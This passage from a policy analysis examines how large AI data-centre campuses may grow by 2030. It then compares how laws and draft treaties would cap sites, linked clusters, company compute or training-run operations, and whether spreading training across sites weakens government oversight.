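Published projections mostly fall within or just above this range. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated past trends to about 9 GW in 2030. To reach that from the Wisconsin campus, the record would have to grow 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year after May 2028, slightly faster than the pipeline rate. IFP projected in 2024 that the largest clusters would need around 5 GW by 2030, but it expected developers to spread them over several campuses because of the grid, so the largest single site would be smaller. Epoch AI expects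 linked sites of up to a few gigawatts each, which also implies a largest site in the lower half of the range.

Kiplinger's 2030 ranking may understate how much the largest site will grow, because it lists known projects and leaves out sites that companies have yet to start. The New Mexico site, which ranks first, has only 13 per cent more computing capacity than the Wisconsin site is due to have in 2028, and it has less power. SpaceX says it could add 10 GW in 2027 alone, spread over several locations. Analysts at SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and colleagues' article, consider the expansion feasible, according to TechRadar. Even a small part of it at one location could change the ranking.

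### Observations in 2027 and 2028

The size of the largest site at the end of 2027 will be the clearest early sign of how fast it is growing. At the rate since 2024, it would have about 3 GW of IT power by then. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned sites for that date is Colossus 2, with only about 1.5 GW. If SpaceXAI gets the roughly 2.7 GW of supply that analysts think Colossus 2 needs, the site could have 2.0 to 2.3 GW of IT power, and growth would be faster than the list implies. If Colossus 2 stays near 1.3 GW and no other site passes it, even the growth rate implied by the list will look too high.

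The size of the largest site at the end of 2028 will distinguish the projections less well, because they differ by less than a factor of two at that date and Epoch AI's estimates of power can be wrong by a factor of 1.4. Construction will be more informative. Large sites have taken between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of work to reach their first gigawatt, so a site that will exceed 6 GW in 2030 should have power plants, new transmission lines or cleared land by late 2028. Work on Microsoft's six northern buildings in Wisconsin or on the later phases of Meta's Hyperion would make 3 to 4 GW more likely. If both companies stop at their current phases, the projection without growth becomes the best guide.

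How companies use available power shows more about whether linking campuses is slowing the growth of the largest site than the size of that site does. The best evidence that linked sites are replacing larger single sites would come if Microsoft left approved buildings in Wisconsin unbuilt, even though the grid could supply them, and opened new linked sites elsewhere. If it built in both places, linked sites would be adding to large sites. Finished buildings without electricity would again point to a shortage of power.

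Linking could have a much larger effect once companies want 10 GW for a single training run. They could split the run across three linked campuses of 3.3 GW, each within the limits of today's transmission lines, instead of building one 10 GW campus. The largest site would then be a third of the size it might otherwise have reached, assuming a company could have found 10 GW in one place.

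## What a cap would have to count

A cap on the size of each site would not limit the size of a linked cluster. Both Fairwater campuses and all four of Google's Iowa and Nebraska campuses would have easily complied with a cap set in early November 2026 at the power of the largest site. To count linked campuses together, a law would have to limit the capacity of the whole cluster, the total capacity of one company or the number of operations in one training run. All three are harder to observe from outside than the size of a site.

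### Five quantities a law could limit

A site's power is the easiest quantity to check. Epoch AI can estimate it roughly from outside, and a meter would be far more accurate. Linking two sites doesn't change the power of either one, and installing new chips doesn't necessarily change a site's power.

A limit on a site's computing capacity would count the new chips. Satellite images don't show what is inside the racks, so a government would need the owner's inventory or inspectors to count the chips. It would also have to choose a unit. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, but a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defines the H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed. A chip that runs no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit would count for twice as much under the treaty's definition as under Epoch's. Linking sites doesn't change a site's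 capacity either, because each site keeps its own chips.

The capacity of a linked cluster rises as soon as a company connects a new site, even if no training run ever uses the connection. Of the three capacity measures, it comes closest to measuring the largest machine a developer can train a model on, but outsiders can't easily tell which sites belong to the cluster. Microsoft, for example, has not named the older supercomputers connected to Fairwater Atlanta.

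A developer's total capacity includes every chip it can use, wherever the chips are, so linking sites doesn't change the total, and neither does building ten small sites instead of one large one. Regulators could work out the total from chip purchases and leases, but they would have to decide whether to count chips by owner or by user. Amazon owns New Carlisle, for example, but Anthropic uses it. The total can also change quickly, because companies can sometimes cancel leases at short notice. A limit on the total would restrict serving users as well as training, and serving users took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025.

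The number of operations in a training run measures the work done, so it is the same whether the developer uses one site or ten. Satellite images don't show it, so a regulator would need the developer's records or a way to verify what the chips are doing.

### How laws and drafts define a cluster

The United States has already had a legal definition of a large AI cluster, although its purpose was reporting and it set no maximum size. Executive Order 14110, in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report any cluster that met three conditions:

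- The machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- Data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) connected them.
- Together they could theoretically do 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, equivalent to about 50,500 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic.

Under the first condition, the two Fairwater sites would be separate clusters no matter how much fibre connected them. The order also required companies to report on certain powerful models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever the training took place.

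The Commerce Department dropped the co-location condition in a proposed rule in September 2024. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) covers machines "transitively connected by data center networking" of more than 300 Gbps and keeps the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. "Transitively" means that if one machine connects to a second and the second to a third, all three belong to the same cluster. The notice gives no reason for the change.

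Microsoft says its network could carry up to 400,000 Gbps, so the two Fairwater sites would probably have counted as one cluster. However, the proposed rule doesn't define "data center networking", which could mean only the network inside a data centre. If the term includes long-distance links, 300 Gbps is a very low threshold for a company like Microsoft, whose cloud network has over 4 million Gbps of long-distance capacity. The rule might then treat most of a cloud company's AI sites as one cluster, including sites that never train a model together.

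The choice of definition would make little difference to who has to report. Even Papillion, the smallest of Google's four western campuses by computing capacity, has about twice the threshold on its own. Under a cap, however, the definition would determine whether Microsoft has one cluster of 1.2 million H100-equivalents or two much smaller ones. Neither text is a current basis for regulation. A later executive order revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code, and the proposed rule was meant to carry out that order.

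The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. Its definition is much broader. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory, if the chips are in the same place, the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbps, or they are "networked to perform workloads together".

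The last test has no minimum distance or bandwidth, so it would cover Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo run, whose regions exchanged updates at only 2 to 5 Gbps. As low-communication training improves, a definition based on what the chips do together will stay useful longer than one based on the speed of their connections.

The draft limits the size of training runs, not the size of clusters. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal unless the treaty's technical body made an exception. At 30 per cent of peak speed, New Carlisle could do 10²⁴ operations in about 34 minutes. The treaty's parties would also have to put every covered cluster in a declared facility, open it to monitoring and update a register of the chips and their connections every 90 days.

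The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents comes from these limits on runs. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s at half their peak speed would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A limit on unmonitored capacity therefore reinforces the limit on operations, because a prohibited run would take impractically long on a small cluster.

A limit on operations also needs a definition of a training run. The draft counts any process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. The Commerce Department's definition covers any process by which a model learns from data. Both definitions leave open whether to count the chips that only generate a model's attempts at problems. In INTELLECT-2, those chips used four times as much computing power as the training chips, so counting them would make that phase of the run five times larger. Developers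 can easily move this work to another site, and a regulator that looked only at the training site would miss most of the phase's computing.

### Limits in megawatts

American bills and orders already use megawatts to define an AI data centre, but for purposes other than capping its size. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt the construction and upgrading of all AI data centres until Congress passed new safeguards. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site of more than 20 MW with very dense racks or liquid cooling.

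The bill treats "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" under common ownership or operation as one data centre. The two Fairwater campuses would be one data centre if fibre counts as a connection, but two if "connected" refers only to land or buildings. The difference hardly matters for a moratorium that stops construction at both, but it would matter a great deal if a later law used the same definition for a size limit.

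A moratorium would still, in effect, cap each site at the size it had reached. If it had taken effect in early November 2026, New Carlisle would have stayed at 1,037 MW and Fairwater Wisconsin at 369 MW. The bill's definition of a data centre includes server racks, so its ban on upgrades might also stop owners from installing faster chips, which a limit in megawatts would allow. But the bill doesn't define upgrading or mention new fibre between existing sites.

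The bill is a long way from becoming law. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists the House version's latest action as referral to two committees on 24 June. Local restrictions have gone further, with more than 100 communities having adopted data-centre moratoriums by March, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A moratorium in one county gives a company another reason to look for power elsewhere and connect its sites.

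The White House's July 2025 order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* uses a power threshold to encourage construction. It is meant to speed up permits for data-centre projects, which it defines as facilities that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI.

### A limit set in November 2026

Suppose that a government sets a limit in early November 2026 at the size of the largest existing site. By power, that site is New Carlisle, with 1,037 MW. By computing capacity, it is Colossus 2, with 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. The limit on operations in the table is what Colossus 2 could do in 100 days if all its chips averaged 30 per cent of their peak speed:

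$$1{,}112{,}000 \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times 0.3 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}\ \text{s} \approx 5.7 \times 10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The same assumptions apply to the other builders in the run row. The cluster and run rows are also based on the assumption that Google has connected its four western campuses, which it has not confirmed. In the company row, the company is Anthropic for New Carlisle and the site owner for each of the other two columns.

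| Quantity | Limit | New Carlisle | Two Fairwater sites | Google, Iowa and Nebraska |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of each site | 1,037 MW | 1,037 MW: at the limit | 636 and 369 MW: under | 141 to 237 MW: under |
| Computing capacity of each site | 1,112,000 | 818,000: under | 769,000 and 446,000: under | 101,000 to 339,000: under |
| Power of the linked cluster | 1,037 MW | 1,037 MW: at the limit | 1,005 MW: under | 852 MW: under |
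| Computing capacity of the linked cluster | 1,112,000 | 818,000: under | 1,215,000: over | 837,000: under |
| Total computing capacity of the company | 1,112,000 | Anthropic, over 1.1 million: over | Microsoft, about 1.6 million: over | Google, at least 1.6 million: over |
| Operations in a 100-day run | 5.7 × 10²⁷ | 4.2 × 10²⁷: under | 6.2 × 10²⁷: over | 4.3 × 10²⁷: under |

A limit on site power would stop Amazon's largest campus, New Carlisle, from growing, even though it has less computing capacity than either Colossus 2 or the Fairwater pair. Amazon could still build elsewhere, and the other companies would have a lot of room at their sites. Microsoft could bring both Fairwater sites up to the limit and have a linked cluster of 2,074 MW. Google could have 4,148 MW at its four campuses, almost five times what they have now.

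The Fairwater pair is under the limit for a linked cluster by power but over it by computing capacity. Both margins are smaller than the likely error in Epoch AI's estimates, so a government could not enforce either limit from outside estimates alone. If the limit had been set at the end of November instead, after Colossus 2 expanded, it would have been a fifth higher by power and a third higher by computing capacity, and the Fairwater pair would have complied on both measures.

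Anthropic's total counts only New Carlisle, Colossus 1 and a small share of Colossus 2. Even so, every company in that row is over the limit, because the limit is based on the size of one site, which is a poor baseline for a company's total. A limit on company totals that left existing equipment alone would have to be at least as high as the largest company's total.

The figure for operations has the opposite problem. The limit of 5.7 × 10²⁷ is about eleven times the largest run Epoch AI knew of when it designed its 10 GW cluster in 2025, because owners use their sites for much more than one run. The limit would also depend on an arbitrary choice of 100 days. New Carlisle would reach that limit in 136 days. A baseline for runs should therefore come from the size of actual runs.

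Drafters could start from an estimate of what is safe instead of the largest existing quantity. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ operations because they expect models trained with less than that to be safe with current methods. This is below the 3 × 10²⁴ used for DeepSeek-V3. As a precedent they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships to meet the new limits. Linking campuses would not distort this kind of baseline, because it doesn't depend on the size of any site. But nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and better training methods lower the amount over time.

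### Whether spreading weakens oversight

Kryś and colleagues argue that governments will find it harder to detect large training runs as developers spread them over more sites. They expect that limited electricity supply will push more companies to do this, which would weaken rules that assume a single large data centre.

The concern about shutting down dangerous models applies mainly to volunteer networks, where no company is in charge. Microsoft and Google can each stop a training run at all their own sites. Linking those sites makes the companies' capacity harder to measure, but it doesn't make it harder to find someone responsible.

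Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can oversee computing power, think the fears about detection are overstated. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that only around a dozen companies own enough data centre capacity for frontier training, even across several locations. Governments could follow those companies' chip purchases and get information about large customers from the firms that rent out computing. Each site would still be too large to hide, and linking the sites would take visible construction work.

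In 2024 the Commerce Department expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed its thresholds for models and clusters, which supports the claim that the list of companies would be short. Scher and colleagues believe that intelligence services could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and they consider those with more than 100,000 hard to hide. All seven campuses in the worked example are above 100,000.

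The argument about fibre is weaker. Microsoft built part of its AI WAN from cables it already had, so a new link doesn't always need a new trench. Even when construction is visible, observers can't tell from it how much data the finished link can carry.

Chip purchases are also harder to track from outside than the argument suggests. Google uses its own TPUs, and outside estimates of its capacity depend heavily on assumptions about them. A government could solve this by requiring Google to report its chips. It would then rely on disclosure and inspection, and use satellite images to check for unreported sites.

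The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest cloud companies to keep leading AI development, and they think chip export controls will remain useful because spreading a training run across sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. Heim and Pilz show that governments can still identify the companies to regulate. But even an easily identified company could avoid a limit on the size of each site by training at several compliant ones.

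Transformer notes that reinforcement learning could make oversight harder, because developers might no longer need such large sites or so much fibre. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher, told the publication that this was highly uncertain. The construction plans for 2028 suggest that very large sites will remain common for at least a few years. Even if sites became smaller, having only a few owners to monitor would help regulators.

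### What a limit on sites would still do

A site limit of 1,037 MW would affect all five of the largest planned campuses. Together they are due to have 9,101 MW of IT power, but the limit would allow them only 5,185 MW. Their developers would have to build the other 3,916 MW elsewhere, enough to fill almost four more sites of the maximum size. Finding and developing those sites would take time and slow some companies down, especially those that had already secured land and power for one very large campus.

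After that delay, the limit would do little to restrain synchronous training at linked sites, because fibre costs little compared with the buildings and chips. The limit would be more effective if researchers adopted a training method that worked only within one campus, because limiting the site would then also limit the training run.

A site limit would also cap the demand that one campus can place on its local grid. A law intended to protect electricity customers could reasonably count megawatts at each site and ignore links to distant sites, though it would be a poor way to limit the largest AI model.

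Large sites also help inspectors, so a low site limit could make other rules harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues want countries to keep their chips in few enough places to monitor, and their draft treaty would let its technical body order further consolidation. A company that wanted 10 GW would need ten sites under a limit of 1,037 MW but a hundred under a limit of 100 MW, which would give inspectors ten times as many places to visit.
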